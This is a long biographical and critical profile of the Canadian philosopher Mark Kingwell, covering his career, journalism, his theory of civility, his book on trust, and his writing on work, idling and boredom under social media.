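# Mark Kingwell: philosopher, essayist and writer on AI and personhood

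## Education, university career and journalism

Mark Kingwell (born 1963) is a Canadian philosopher, essayist and critic who has taught at the University of Toronto since 1993. His fields are social and political theory, the philosophy of art, architecture and design, and 20th-century continental philosophy, a mainly German and French tradition. Since 1995 he has published more than twenty books, including a study of civility that won the Spitz Prize for political theory, a bestseller on happiness, a fishing memoir and a history of the Empire State Building. *Singular Creatures* (2022) is about robots and their possible rights.

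Kingwell has also written for newspapers and magazines since he was a student. An academic who does this is usually called a "public intellectual", a scholar or writer who addresses the general public, not only colleagues in the same field, on matters of common concern. The Canadian Encyclopedia's entry *Mark Kingwell* instead calls him a "public philosopher" and describes an audience ranging from readers of scholarly journals to readers of the *National Post*, a daily newspaper.

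### Toronto, Edinburgh and Yale

Kingwell earned an honours BA in philosophy and English from Toronto (1985), an MLitt (a research master's degree) in the same subjects from Edinburgh (1987), and an MPhil (1989) and a PhD (1991) in philosophy from Yale, according to Trinity College's *Prof. Mark Kingwell*.

In *How he got here* (2011), a profile in the University of Toronto's student newspaper, *The Varsity*, Kingwell recalled that he had no plan to become an academic even while writing his doctorate, because it "didn't seem like a proper occupation". He entered the university's St. Michael's College in the early 1980s and joined *The Varsity* in his first year. He later became its editor-in-chief, extended his degree to five years to make time for the work, and came to consider the editing the most important thing he did as an undergraduate. He also worked in a video store and, for a while,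 wore a clown suit to hand out flyers for a record shop on Yonge Street. He hated his undergraduate course in the philosophy of art, now one of his main fields, and became interested in the subject only as a teaching assistant at Yale. He valued the Toronto department's historical approach, which let students place whatever interested them within the longer history of philosophy.

For much of this time, journalism was his more likely career. The *Globe and Mail*, a national daily based in Toronto, employed him as a reporter in the summers after his first degree and offered him a full-time job when he finished at Edinburgh. He turned it down for Yale because, as he told The Varsity, he did not want to stop doing philosophy yet. He continued to work for the newspaper, and wrote both news reports and editorials for it between 1985 and 1991.

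He had two doctoral supervisors at Yale, Georgia Warnke in philosophy and Bruce Ackerman in law and political science. Warnke taught philosophy there from 1982 to 1991, according to Beloit College's *Georgia Warnke*. She works on democratic theory, critical theory (the study of society in order to criticise it), hermeneutics (the theory of interpretation), and race, sex and gender. PhilPeople's *Georgia Warnke* lists her books, which include one on Hans-Georg Gadamer, the German philosopher most closely associated with hermeneutics, and *Justice and Interpretation* (1993). Ackerman is a political philosopher and constitutional scholar. The American Academy in Berlin, where he held a fellowship in 2015, counts among his major works *Social Justice in the Liberal State* (1980) and *We the People*, a multi-volume constitutional history.

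Kingwell's next writings reflect both supervisors' interests. One of his first scholarly articles was "Interpretation, Dialogue, and the Just Citizen" (1993), and his first book, *A Civil Tongue* (1995), grew out of work he began at Yale. The book treats justice as something that citizens work out by talking to one another. Penn State University Press's page for the book names four well-known theorists of this kind, including his former teacher Ackerman, who in Kingwell's view left the problem without a fully satisfactory answer.

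### The university career

In the two years after his doctorate, Kingwell held a postdoctoral fellowship at Toronto and York universities (1991–93) and lectured at Yale, at Toronto and then at York. The University of Toronto's research directory entry, *Mark Kingwell*, gives the dates of his later appointments. He became an assistant professor at Toronto in 1993, an associate professor with tenure (a permanent appointment) in 1998, and a full professor in 2002. He has his office at the university's Trinity College, where he became an associate in 2002 and a fellow in 2004. He was associate chair of the philosophy department from 2009 to 2011 and again in 2016–17.

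Kingwell has also held Toronto appointments outside philosophy. He has been a faculty associate of the graduate school of architecture, landscape and design since 2004, and held the same position at the university's Cities Centre from 2008 to 2010. His books cover related subjects: *Nearest Thing to Heaven* (2006), on the Empire State Building; *Concrete Reveries* (2008), on consciousness and the city; *Rites of Way* (2009), a collection on public space that he edited with Patrick Turmel; and *The Ethics of Architecture* (2021). This range fits what he told the student paper about his own path, that generalists adapt better than specialists and that choosing a specialty too early can be a mistake.

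His main visiting posts were at Clare Hall, Cambridge, in 1999, the Center for the Study of Law and Society at Berkeley in 2000, and Baruch College of the City University of New York, where he was Weissman Distinguished Professor of Humanities in 2002. He was a visiting fellow at the University of Chicago in 2015–16 and lectured at the Escola da Cidade, a school of architecture in São Paulo, in 2019.

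The University of Toronto philosophy department's page, *Mark Kingwell*, lists an honorary doctorate of fine arts from the Nova Scotia College of Art and Design in 2000, awarded for his contributions to theory and criticism. It also lists the Faculty of Arts and Science's Outstanding Teaching Award in 2010 and the President's Teaching Award in 2011. At about that time he regularly taught the department's introductory course, PHL100, knowing that most of his students would never take philosophy again. He wanted them at least to encounter the most interesting arguments anyone has made about what people are doing here on earth.

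In 2018 he became a fellow of the Royal Society of Canada, the country's national academy, and of the Royal Society of Arts in Britain. The department announced both fellowships in the University of Toronto's *Mark Kingwell named fellow of prestigious Royal Society of Canada* (2018). In 2020 his work on boredom won an award for media ecology.

The department's list includes a 2012 Governor General's Literary Award, one of Canada's chief book prizes. That award was for the French translation of Kingwell's book on the pianist Glenn Gould, and it went to the translator, Alain Roy. The citation in the Governor General of Canada's *2012 Governor General's Literary Awards* (2012) praises Roy's concision and precision.

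### Newspapers and magazines

Kingwell kept writing journalism after he began earning a professor's salary. He wrote a political column for the *National Post*, and his articles have appeared in publications as varied as the *New York Times Magazine*, *Canadian Art* and *Auto Racing Weekly*. *Marginalia* (1999), *Practical Judgments* (2002) and *Nothing for Granted* (2005) collect his essays and columns. He won Canadian National Magazine Awards for essay-writing in 2002 and for columns in 2004.

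He is also a contributing editor of *Harper's Magazine*, the New York monthly. A contributing editor is normally a writer with a standing connection to a magazine who supplies articles and sometimes ideas, but does not work in its office or edit other people's copy. Kingwell has contributed essays on political and cultural questions, with some theory in them. He also still writes for general readers. In December 2025 the online magazine HiLoBrow published *BROKEN KNOWLEDGE (15)* (Kingwell, 2025), part of an exchange of letters about science fiction with Joshua Glenn, his co-author on three comic glossaries.

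When Kingwell worked on *The Varsity* in the 1980s, some people there still held the 1960s belief that objectivity in reporting was a false ideal. He thought this was mostly an excuse for laziness and a way of treating journalism as a branch of fiction. Some forty years later, in *Authority, polarization, and compassion*, an interview for the same newspaper, he told Angubua (2024) that he had partly come to agree with it. He now sees a place for first-person reporting of the kind Tom Wolfe wrote in the 1960s, provided that the writer tries to be fair, the work can be verified, and readers can tell the opinions from the facts.

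Kingwell worries more about a reporter who is addicted to being right, and who uses objectivity as a blunt instrument to declare that "This is the truth", than about an activist, because the activist's agenda is easier to see. But an agenda is much harder to see for readers who share it, and Kingwell himself warned in the same conversation that polarised readers retreat into bubbles and stay there. He wants the press to be accurate and to fulfil its old public duty of checking the powerful; he was not recommending activism. The quarrel over objectivity may be partly about the word itself, since many editors have always used "objective" to mean something close to a report that keeps its opinions separate and that a stranger can check.

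### The philosopher in public

Kingwell's distrust of the neutral observer also shows in how he writes philosophy. He told Angubua that he uses personal anecdotes to ground philosophical arguments and to unsettle the authority of the text. One example is an extract from his essay collection *Unruly Voices* (2012), which appeared in *Thursday Thinkpiece* on the Canadian legal site Slaw. It begins at a dinner, where a judge who has just learned what he does for a living asks him what his students will *do* with that.

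Kingwell argues that it is a mistake to defend a philosophy degree by its usefulness, even when the defence is true. He accepts that philosophy students do very well on the LSAT, the admission test for law schools, and that some become judges, but he thinks anyone who uses this defence has already accepted that a degree must justify itself by being useful. He calls that assumption the standard position, with usefulness understood as career success and measured above all in money. To show how common it is, he cites a 2010 survey of 12,500 students, in which 9 per cent gave a good general education as their most important reason for going to university and almost 70 per cent wanted a good job or training for a particular career. He also argues that the standard position hollows out the part of education that teaches criticism, and that those who hold it are therefore "enemies of democracy".

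The first half of this is persuasive. The second assumes that a democracy depends on citizens with the habit of criticism, and that they acquire it by studying the humanities at university. Few people would dispute the first assumption. The other is an empirical claim, and figures on why students enrol do not establish it, since people can also pick up the habit from a newspaper, a union or an argumentative family. Kingwell himself also defends philosophy by its usefulness. A year earlier he had told The Varsity that it makes people better citizens and perhaps better people, and that nothing has greater practical value. He seems to object to wealth as the measure of usefulness.

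In *Unruly Voices*, a 2012 interview about the same collection, *Harper's Magazine* asked Kingwell how philosophers could compel the public to reflect. He replied that they cannot. Reflection has to start from within, and a philosopher can only provoke it, as Socrates did, by being "irritating and indigestible". He compares this to a grain of sand that gets inside an oyster's shell and becomes a pearl. Because an irritant works only if it gets in, he prefers to speak of seduction. The philosopher has to draw people close enough for an unsettling idea to take hold, and charm and humour sometimes do that better than argument. This explains much about how he writes, including the dinner party. It also carries a risk, which he recognised when the interview turned to rhetoric. He said that civic life needs the art of persuasion in the service of truth, but that the same skills for hire produce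 attack advertisements. The difference lies in the speaker's regard for truth, which an audience charmed by a good performer is badly placed to check.

The Canadian Encyclopedia reports that some academics, whom it does not name, have criticised Kingwell for the amount of "non-scholarly" work he does. He replies there that he is following Socrates and that it is "always good to be in the company of Socrates". This is a reasonable defence of talking to the public, but it does not show that any particular column is good philosophy. Critics who find such work thin will want to see scholarly work, and he has published plenty. The department's list of his scholarly articles runs from "Is It Rational To Be Polite?" (1993) through "Two Concepts of Pluralism" (1998) and "Husserl's Sense of Wonder" (2000) to a 2019 paper, written with Lauren Bialystok, on the ethics of the women's category in sport.

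## Political philosophy: civility, citizenship and trust

In his first book, *A Civil Tongue* (1995), Kingwell asks how people who will never agree about what makes a life good can still settle, by talking, what is just. Citizens of every liberal democracy have such disagreements, often for reasons of religion or upbringing that argument is unlikely to change, yet must live under one set of laws. Political theorists call this condition pluralism. A bookseller's description of the book gives abortion, gender equality, public welfare and taxation as examples of the disputes he had in mind. In 1997 the book won the Spitz Prize from the Conference for the Study of Political Thought.

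### Justice as civility

An older approach, associated with Immanuel Kant, looks for principles that any rational being would have to accept, whatever its religion or way of life. By the 1990s many philosophers found this too dry to be useful to actual citizens. They looked instead for principles of justice in conversation among citizens, a shift that Penn State University Press calls a "dialogic turn". These philosophers included Kingwell's teacher Ackerman, the German social theorist Jürgen Habermas, the American pragmatist Richard Rorty, and Alasdair MacIntyre, best known for reviving virtue ethics. Kingwell drew on all four for a model he called "justice as civility".

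Kingwell himself argues that in a society already divided over the good life, a philosopher who offers one more theory of it only adds another party to the quarrel. Citizens can make better use of guidance on justifying their choices to one another, or "just talking", with a pun on "just". But talk does not automatically produce justice, because people can lie, shout or refuse to listen, and the principles that come out of such a conversation have no special claim on anyone who lost it. The participants therefore need a virtue, a settled trait of character, which Kingwell calls civility. It consists of restraint in what one says and attention to what others say. He developed the idea from popular books on etiquette and from sociolinguistics, the study of how people use language in social life, both unusual sources for a political theorist.

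A reader quoted by the publisher summarizes the thesis as saying that civility is a precondition of justice where people disagree about morals, and that people looking for just rules would end up endorsing it. This is nearly circular, since the conversation that is supposed to justify civility cannot begin without it. The circularity may be harmless, because people who argue about rules have usually accepted a few already, such as taking turns, and can decide later whether those were good. But someone who does not want the conversation, or wants only to win it, has little reason to accept the argument. Kingwell believes most citizens want public discussion, and his argument depends heavily on whether he is right.

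Kingwell distinguishes civility from politeness, most clearly in an essay in *Unruly Voices* (2012), which The Rumpus summarised in a 2013 piece of the same title. Politeness, on this account, is a set of customs that smooth social life, including such matters as how to pick one's teeth. The word comes from the Latin for "to polish". At its worst, politeness disguises vice, as when managers restructure a company to exploit its lowest-paid workers and are exquisitely polite throughout. Civility, by contrast, affects the political process itself. Kingwell calls it the air that citizens must all breathe to negotiate their differences.

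Civility is also different from deference. David Hume, the 18th-century Scottish philosopher, praised a "mutual deference of civility" that leads people to give up their own inclinations for those of their companions, a line quoted in Reiheld's *Asking Too Much?*. Kingwell asks for less, since he described Canada's culture of toleration to Harper's Magazine as negotiating differences rather than eliminating them, and people can negotiate without giving way. Zurn's *Political Civility* (2013) argues more generally that a civil person may take a principled stand, refuse to compromise, remain loyal to a party and even break an unjust law in non-violent protest.

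A dispute over masks can show what civility requires. In an interview with McNeely (2025) for the University of Toronto's arts faculty, Kingwell said that many people find mask mandates perfectly reasonable, while others find them an insult to their liberty. Suppose that a city council is deciding, during an epidemic, whether bus passengers must wear masks. A nurse speaks for the rule and a shopkeeper against it. To be civil, the nurse must give reasons that the shopkeeper can assess, such as how full the hospital is and how far masks reduce infection, and it would help if she said when the rule should lapse. She should not tell him that he wants old people to die. The shopkeeper must turn "nobody tells me what to do" into a claim that others can weigh, such as that a government needs strong evidence before it regulates what people wear on their faces, and that the evidence for masks is weak.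 If the evidence turns out to be strong, he has to respond to it instead of calling the nurse a tyrant.

Neither of them has to change sides. They may agree on every fact and still disagree about how much liberty to give up for how much safety. When the council votes, one of them will lose, but the loser will at least have heard reasons and had a chance to answer them. Zurn adds another requirement, a fairly thick skin, because people differ in how they express themselves and in what they count as rude. But if the shopkeeper believes that the hospital invented its figures, civility will not help them much. Kingwell took up that problem almost thirty years later, in his book on trust.

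### Who decides what is civil

Calls for civility have a poor record when they come from people in power. Levine, in *incivility*, recalls that respectable opponents of the American civil rights movement typically accused its leaders of ignoring "the civilities" to block its progress. Reiheld, a philosopher at Southern Illinois University, argues that a duty of civility without exceptions makes the powerless moderate their demands for redress and obliges everyone to rank civility above all their other moral commitments. *Legitimizing Public Discourse* (2002), a conference paper that Raymie McKerrow co-wrote, describes how demands for civility silence people. Everyone is welcome to join the discussion if they are civil, but the people already in it decide what "civil" means, so they can dismiss a complaint for its tone without ever answering it.

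These writers criticise civility in general, and Kingwell's distinction between civility and politeness is a partial answer to them. A polite oppressor is not civil in his sense, and by the same reasoning a protester who breaks the rules of etiquette need not be uncivil. His idea of civility also requires listeners to pay attention, which a council has already failed to do if it ignores a group until it shouts.

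In practice, though, the distinction is hard to apply. Zurn, drawing on the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun, argues that people can show respect only through their society's conventions, which may themselves be unequal. A man who holds a door open for a woman may be showing respect, or reinforcing an old idea of what women need. Whoever judges whether an angry speech is only bad manners or a refusal to treat others as fellow citizens will often be the person at whom the speaker is angry. Zurn would keep the ideal of civility but be wary of those who invoke it, which Kingwell could easily accept. Reiheld would keep civility as a form of respect for persons and allow exceptions to it. Those exceptions are more awkward for Kingwell, because he makes civility a precondition of justice, which leaves less room for them than treating it as one value among several.

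### Citizenship and rudeness

Kingwell was interested in whether behaving well makes sense for the person who does it even before his first book, *A Civil Tongue*. In 1993 he published an article titled "Is It Rational To Be Polite?". After the book came "Defending Political Virtue" (1996) and *The World We Want* (2000), his book on citizenship.

By the time of *Unruly Voices* he had become gloomier about what citizens can achieve through ordinary politics. He told Harper's that *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision in which the US Supreme Court struck down limits on independent corporate spending in election campaigns, had sealed wealth's capture of the political system. He proposed "fugitive democracy", meaning a democracy without politics, which people might practise by enjoying public space in stealthy or playful ways its owners had not planned. He connected this with the "right to the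 city", a phrase from the French urban theorist Henri Lefebvre, who held that everyone living in a city has a claim on all the possibilities it offers. Kingwell described his answer as that of "a socialist who finds anarchism more and more attractive". The idea is appealing as a way to use public space, but it is hard to see how it would reduce the influence of money on elections.

His essay on incivility in the same collection is more exact. The University of Toronto philosophy department lists it under the title "'Fuck You' and Other Salutations: Incivility as a Collective Action Problem". In a collective action problem of the simplest kind, each person does better by acting in a certain way whatever the others do, but when everyone acts that way they all do worse than they could have done. Two rival candidates can serve as an illustration, with invented scores for how well each comes out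 of a campaign:

| | Rival is civil | Rival is rude |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate is civil** | Candidate 3, rival 3 | Candidate 1, rival 4 |
| **Candidate is rude** | Candidate 4, rival 1 | Candidate 2, rival 2 |

The candidate scores higher by being rude whatever the rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival is civil and 2 instead of 1 if the rival is rude. The rival can reason the same way, so both turn rude and score 2 each, although they could have scored 3 each by staying civil.

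According to The Rumpus, Kingwell regards political speech as a contest in which speakers whose arguments lack logic use insults to gain ground. Civics for Life's *Civil Discourse in Public Policy*, which cites him, describes civil discourse as a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they help maintain it. Kingwell argues that the party that does not expect to benefit from following the rules tends to break them first, and its opponent then replies with something ruder. In his account, *Citizens United* made this worse by opening a way to pay for insults and accusations without having to answer for them. Campaign costs and abuse then rise together, and policy debate stops.

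Unlike *A Civil Tongue*, this argument can appeal to someone who only wants to win. It shows that mutual rudeness leaves both speakers worse off, but a candidate who stops while the other carries on does worse still, dropping from 2 to 1. Something else has to restrain them both, perhaps a rule or voters who punish abuse. The Rumpus's reviewer doubted that a logical demonstration would move those citizens who hold their beliefs with a moral fervour that outweighs any concern for civility or democracy.

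Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Civil Disagreement*, a review of a book by Edward Langerak, makes one case for using the argument anyway. Philosophers who defend civility usually presume that citizens reason with one another in a working public forum. If money and ideology have destroyed that forum, showing that incivility defeats itself may be more effective than continuing to praise restraint. The review also warns that such an argument will look cynical to idealists, and that using it may mean giving up what they most wanted to defend.

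### Question Authority

Kingwell turned from speech to trust in *Question Authority: A Polemic about Trust in Five Meditations*. The book's five parts cover politics, academia, the media, religion and science. *The Bibliophile*, the newsletter of its publisher, Biblioasis, gives the publication date as 5 November 2024 and the American date as 11 February, which would explain why the University of Toronto's *Philosophy News* dates the book 2025.

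Kingwell told McNeely that rulers can impose authority by force, but that genuine authority depends on trust, which has to come from the people subject to it. Americans now trust their government less than they used to. In *Excerpt from Question Authority*, published by Quill and Quire, he cites a 2024 Pew Research Center finding that only 2 per cent of Americans trusted the government to do the right thing "just about always", and 21 per cent most of the time. Their trust also depends on which party is in power.

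His diagnosis is "doxaholism", his coinage from the Greek *doxa* ("opinion") for an addiction to conviction. Being right feels good, so people want more of the feeling, and to get it they need others to be wrong. He finds the condition among both progressives and conservatives, and blames it for making compromise impossible and weakening faith in all kinds of institutions. The comparison with addiction is partly autobiographical. Kingwell has had two liver transplants because of alcoholism, according to hxlibraries' *Book Review*. He had been working on the idea for some years, and published an article called "Truth, Interpretation, and Addiction to Conviction" in 2018.

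As a remedy, he proposes "compassionate skepticism", which he defines in an extract on the Biblioasis site as "constructive disbelief governed by awareness of shared vulnerability". He means a virtue in Aristotle's sense, a trait acquired by habit that disposes people to act. Moscrop (2024), in *Navigating Discontent in the Age of the Internet*, presented it in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* as a way for the left to confront power without nihilism. A compassionate skeptic keeps questioning authority, but to improve it, and remembers that opponents can suffer too.

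Kingwell acknowledged to Angubua that compassion is easy to criticise. Some critics say that it depends on a sensitivity that not everyone has, and others that it is too soft a basis for policy. He answers that it has a rational foundation as well as an emotional one, since it begins with recognising a vulnerability that everybody shares, and he mentions in passing that some rational agents may not be human. He regards compassionate skepticism, like civility, as a political virtue. He still thinks of politics much as he did in 1995, as a practice in which people owe one another arguments, in this case to justify having things that others lack.

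Kingwell advises individuals to start by distrusting the rush of feeling right. He would also like children to begin philosophy at 12 or 13, when they are good at imagining other worlds. He favours national service, with Norway as one model, and would welcome a revival of Katimavik, a Canadian volunteer programme for young people that dates from 1977.

Dumitrescu (2025), in *Please, Sir?*, admired the book's call for humility but objected that Kingwell asks the public to change its attitude when the institutions may need an overhaul. When a patient arrives at the doctor's with a diagnosis from Google, for example, Kingwell's account would suggest arrogance, whereas she points to long waits, short appointments and overconfident physicians. Steven B. Smith, one of Kingwell's teachers at Yale, similarly argued in Yale Daily News' *Mark Kingwell GRD ’89 GRD ’91 publishes new book about the role*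 (2025) that governments have to show they deserve trust, probably by promising less and performing better.

Kingwell does not deny that people have genuine reasons for distrust, but he rejects the idea, which he attributes to the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, that the problem is entirely structural. He suggests that people also read less, think less rigorously and revise their opinions less often than they used to. This position leaves room for Dumitrescu's point, so the two may differ mainly in emphasis. Her criticism does apply to his remedies, because philosophy lessons and national service might produce better citizens but would not shorten a waiting list or make a health agency admit a mistake.

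A *Winnipeg Free Press* reviewer, in a piece republished by hxlibraries, complains that Kingwell treats all conspiracy theories as baseless, although Watergate and Enron were real conspiracies. Dumitrescu has a related worry about his claim that deferring to authority is sometimes better than thinking for oneself. She asks how anyone is to know when to defer, and whom to believe when authorities disagree. In the *Yale Daily News* interview, Kingwell compares such deference to letting other people fly the plane. Passengers can trust pilots because they know that planes nearly always land safely. Most people have no such record to consult for an economic forecast or a new public health rule, so they have to judge for themselves whom to trust.

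## Happiness, work and boredom: the books on culture and technology

Kingwell's 1998 book on happiness, published as both *Better Living* and *In Pursuit of Happiness*, is a philosophical and cultural critique that ranges, in the words of its subtitle, "from Plato to Prozac". Three newspapers, including the *Los Angeles Times*, named it one of the ten best books of the year.

Kingwell has often returned to the subject of happiness. In HiLobrow's *Wage Slavery — Discuss* (2011), he asked whether there is any happiness in upgrading a cellphone or piling up more tokens than the next person. In *To Be Unborable*, Wells (2019) quotes a later passage in which Kingwell blames the economy for "happiness-destroying envy" of a life that other people always seem to be living somewhere else.

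In *A Response to Comments on Wish I Were Here* (2019), Kingwell defined a happy person as someone with reliable first-order desires and strong second-order desires to have them. A first-order desire is a wish to do or have something, such as to go fishing. A second-order desire is a wish about one's own wishes, such as to be someone who wants to fish. Kingwell noted the awkward result that a willing addict counts as happy, though not as healthy.

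By this definition, people can fail to be happy because they want things they would rather not want, or because they cannot settle on wanting anything. Kingwell's writing on work is mostly about the first problem, and his book on boredom is about the second.

### The work idea

*The Idler's Glossary* (2008) and *The Wage Slave's Glossary* (2011) are small dictionaries of words for working and not working. Joshua Glenn wrote the entries, the cartoonist Seth illustrated them, and Kingwell wrote the introductions. Glenn and Kingwell think that people absorb ideas about work through its vocabulary. The Dish's *The Words Of Work* (2011) gives the example of "downtime", which once meant the time when a machine was out of action and is now a common word for a weekend. Kingwell's example is the Latin word for business, *negotium*, which literally means "not leisure" (*otium*). But the English word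 derived from *otium* is "otiose", which means useless.

He criticizes what he calls the "work idea", the assumption that everyone must work and that work will set them free. In *The Language of Work* (2011), an extract from his introduction to the second glossary, he explains why this idea persists. People accept the need for a job because they know everyone else does, so workers watch themselves, just as they would in front of a surveillance camera that wasn't connected to anything. Work also lets people compete endlessly for status, through things like the size of an office or its number of windows.

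Kingwell thinks all this effort increasingly produces the goods and services needed to keep the system running. He draws on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who argued that industry creates many of the wants it satisfies, and who compared anyone who praises it for satisfying them to an onlooker applauding a squirrel for keeping up with its own wheel. Kingwell calls this a "Bad Infinite", the philosopher Hegel's phrase for a series that goes on forever and arrives nowhere. Business jargon helps to hide the problem. He classes it as "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk by people who do not care whether it is true. The same terms appear in the title of his 2013 paper, "The Work Idea: Wage Slavery, Bullshit, and the Good Infinite". In the Good Infinite, people would see the world as a place of play instead of work.

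The argument applies well to a company whose employees cannot explain its purpose, but much less well to a hospital or a farm. Kingwell credits Herbert Marcuse with the claim that most work results from inefficiency rather than need, but gives no figures to support it. Geist's reviewer, in *Zero Drag and Genius*, found the glossary useful but the text "overwrought in places".

"Wage slavery" is also a contentious phrase. The women who worked in the textile mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, made it popular in the 19th century. Kingwell told Glenn that chattel slavery is far worse, and evil, but that people can also enslave themselves, and that taking a job to escape hardship and shame may only look like a free act. He recognised that this sounds paternalistic, but replied that he and Glenn do not claim to know the right answer about freedom, and that anyone who loves a job should be glad of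 it. Yet he treats "Work is fun!" as the cleverest slogan of work's defenders. His theory therefore gives outsiders no way to tell whether a woman who says she loves her job is fulfilled or deceived, and he leaves her to ask herself.

The second glossary was in the library of the Occupy Wall Street camp in New York, and the police threw it away with the other books when they cleared the site. In an interview excerpted on HiLobrow's *Idler's Glossary & Wage Slave's Glossary*, Kingwell said this was in a way worse than burning the books, because it implied that they were no longer dangerous enough to burn.

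### Idling, laziness and leisure

Kingwell uses "idler" to mean someone who does something for its own sake, and who may work hard at it. The glossaries distinguish the idler from the slacker, a lazy person who avoids work and so still organises the day around it. In a 2008 exchange that Glenn (2011) republished as *Idler Q&A (3)*, Kingwell had just come back from fishing for pike in northern Ontario, which he called the supreme form of idling because it takes total concentration and cannot be reduced to work. He had three books out that year, and said they showed how productive his idling could be.

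Idling also differs from leisure in the everyday sense of time off. A worker who watches a baseball game as a reward for the past week, or to recover for the next one, is still following the working week. Another spectator may watch playfully, for the game itself. Kingwell connects this second attitude with Aristotle's older meaning of leisure, in which free time is for contemplation and is the purpose of a human life. He made the same point in a newspaper column around the time he published *Nach der Arbeit* ("After Work", 2018) in German. *Without Work, Who Do We Become?* (Wringham, 2019) quotes the column.

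Kingwell's tenure makes it easier for him to idle, much as slaves gave Aristotle's citizens leisure by doing the necessary work. He admitted to Glenn that his experience was not typical, and that most of his younger colleagues were too competitive to idle. He still drew the slogan "don't change the system, change yourself!" from the glossaries, though people without a professor's salary would find it harder to follow.

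Kingwell wrote a book about fishing, *Catch and Release* (2003), and one about baseball, *Fail Better* (2017). His writing on boredom reflects the same interest in buildings and cities as his architecture books, and its main examples include airports, toll booths and motel rooms.

### Two kinds of boredom

In the glossaries, boredom is a sign that work has no point, and companies try to relieve it because it lowers productivity. In *Wish I Were Here: Boredom and the Interface* (2019), Kingwell argues that other companies have learned to profit from it. The book builds on two of his 2016 papers, "Boredom and the Origin of Philosophy" and "Boredom, Subjectivity, and the Interface". It won the 2020 Erving Goffman Award in Media Ecology, the study of media as environments people live in.

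Kingwell starts from the psychoanalyst Adam Phillips's description of boredom as "the wish for a desire". For example, a bored person stands in front of a full refrigerator and complains that there is nothing to eat. She has a second-order desire to want something, but no first-order desire for any of the food. Nothing in the refrigerator can give her that first-order desire, so she can neither act nor rest.

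*The Brooklyn Rail*'s review of the book (2019) lists five kinds of boredom that Kingwell distinguishes. One is this tangle of desires. Another is political, the boredom of pointless jobs and of gig workers striving in a "rigged competition". He is suspicious of a third kind, "creative boredom", which treats boredom as preparation for brainstorming and so takes it only half-seriously. He considers the contrast between the other two, philosophical and neoliberal boredom, the book's central point.

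Philosophical boredom is the kind that makes people think about themselves. Arthur Schopenhauer, the 19th-century pessimist, said that life swings like a pendulum between pain and boredom. Martin Heidegger analysed the boredom of waiting for a train in a provincial station. When nothing holds a person's attention, she may notice that she does not know what she wants, and begin to ask what her life is for. In *Why Being Bored Is Good*, The Walrus' extract from the book, Kingwell asks whether boredom could rank with wonder and the fear of death as an origin of philosophy. Boredom can at best be an occasion for philosophy. Kingwell's examples of the truly bored include a prisoner serving life and an incurable insomniac, neither of whom is especially likely to develop a philosophy.

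Neoliberal boredom arises when people keep trying to escape that experience and others profit from their attempts. "Neoliberal" is a critical term for a politics that leaves as much of life as possible to markets. Kingwell calls the place where this happens the Interface, a set of relations that "conjoins individuality, longing, technology, and structural interests". It therefore includes the phone and the app, as well as the person holding the phone, the movements of their thumb, and the companies that earn money from those movements.

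Kingwell sometimes uses "interface" much more broadly. In *Mark Kingwell on Boredom and the Interface*, an essay for the Walker Art Center in Minneapolis, he counts a highway and a subway platform as interfaces, and in the preface to the German edition, *Ich wünschte, ich wäre hier*, he includes doorways and windows. The broader sense works well for describing places where people are on their way to something else, but his argument about profit needs the narrower one, because nobody makes more money when a person lingers in a doorway.

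### Scrolling through a feed

Kingwell compares the stimulation of a social media feed to potato chips for the soul. A man whose train is late, for example, might open a feed on his phone without wanting to see anything in particular. The feed gives him a small desire to see the next post, and then another. A joke, a friend's holiday and an advertisement for shoes each hold his attention for a few seconds and leave him no more satisfied than before.

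An online feed, unlike a newspaper, has no end, and Kingwell thinks the reason is commercial. The company that runs it sells advertisers the time users spend looking, and satisfied users would stop. The company therefore does best by promising relief from boredom and never quite providing it. After ten minutes, a user may be moving his thumb without looking for anything. Kingwell describes this as consuming the Interface "in place of the content".

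The man is also working without pay. The company learns what holds his attention from his pauses and likes, and its algorithms use them to choose his next posts and advertisements. More and more of what he sees is based on his own past behaviour, which is why Kingwell says that users consume themselves. When the train arrives he is as restless as before, and the phone is still the nearest remedy. He has also missed the chance to wonder, as Heidegger did, why the wait was so hard to bear.

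The boredom Kingwell describes is easy to recognise, but it is harder to show that the platform causes it. Bialystok (2019), in *Randomness, Mindfulness, and the Games People Play*, describes playing Scrabble against her phone whenever she has a spare moment, and thinking each time, "This is stupid. I hate this. I'm bored." She offers this in support of Kingwell, and it does support his account of the feeling. But a game of Scrabble ends, and she starts another one anyway, so an endless feed cannot be the whole explanation.

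Kingwell's account also assumes that boredom sends people to their devices. In *Boredom and Media Multitasking*, Drody, Ralph and colleagues (2022) tested a related idea. They showed people videos meant to change how bored they felt, then gave them a demanding memory task during which they could also play an irrelevant video. They found no direct evidence that feeling bored led people to play it. People prone to boredom played it more in one experiment but not in the other. The test was weak, however, because the effect of the first videos soon wore off, and all the groups were equally bored by the end of the task.

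The *Brooklyn Rail* reviewer raises a different objection, that people may simply like scrolling. The reviewer browses restaurant listings when not hungry and considers whether the browsing might be its own reward, but rejects the idea because nobody thinks "I want to scroll". This is a poor reason, since people do many things they enjoy, such as humming, without first thinking that they want to. The objection is also more serious for Kingwell than the reviewer allows. Useless activity done for its own sake is very close to what he praised in the glossaries as idling, so he needs a way to distinguish scrolling from fishing.

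His definition of happiness offers one. The angler is glad to want to fish, while many people who scroll wish they did not. But someone who scrolls for an hour and approves of it is not bored in Kingwell's sense, however much money the company makes. *The Paradox of Boredom Economy* (2026) goes further and argues that people know social media is boring and indulge in it anyway. If so, Kingwell is wrong to call them "unwitting labourers", at least where the boredom is concerned.

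### An old feeling and a new business

Wells, who teaches at the University of Toronto, found a close match for Kingwell's description in Kingsley Amis's 1955 comic novel *That Uncertain Feeling*. Its narrator, a librarian in a small Welsh town, is too restless to read. He knows he will soon want to go to the pub, will not enjoy it, and will then want to come home. His desires cancel one another as a scroller's do, though his only distractions are a window, a book and a drink.

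The idea that too much stimulation can cause boredom also predates the smartphone. Danckert and Gopal (2024), in *Boredom as information processing*, cite the sociologist Orin Klapp, who argued in 1986 that boredom arises when people have too much information as well as when they have too little. Anderson's *Affect and critique* traces the promise to abolish boredom from complaints about the dullness of life under mass production, through the free-market politics that followed, to today's right-wing populism.

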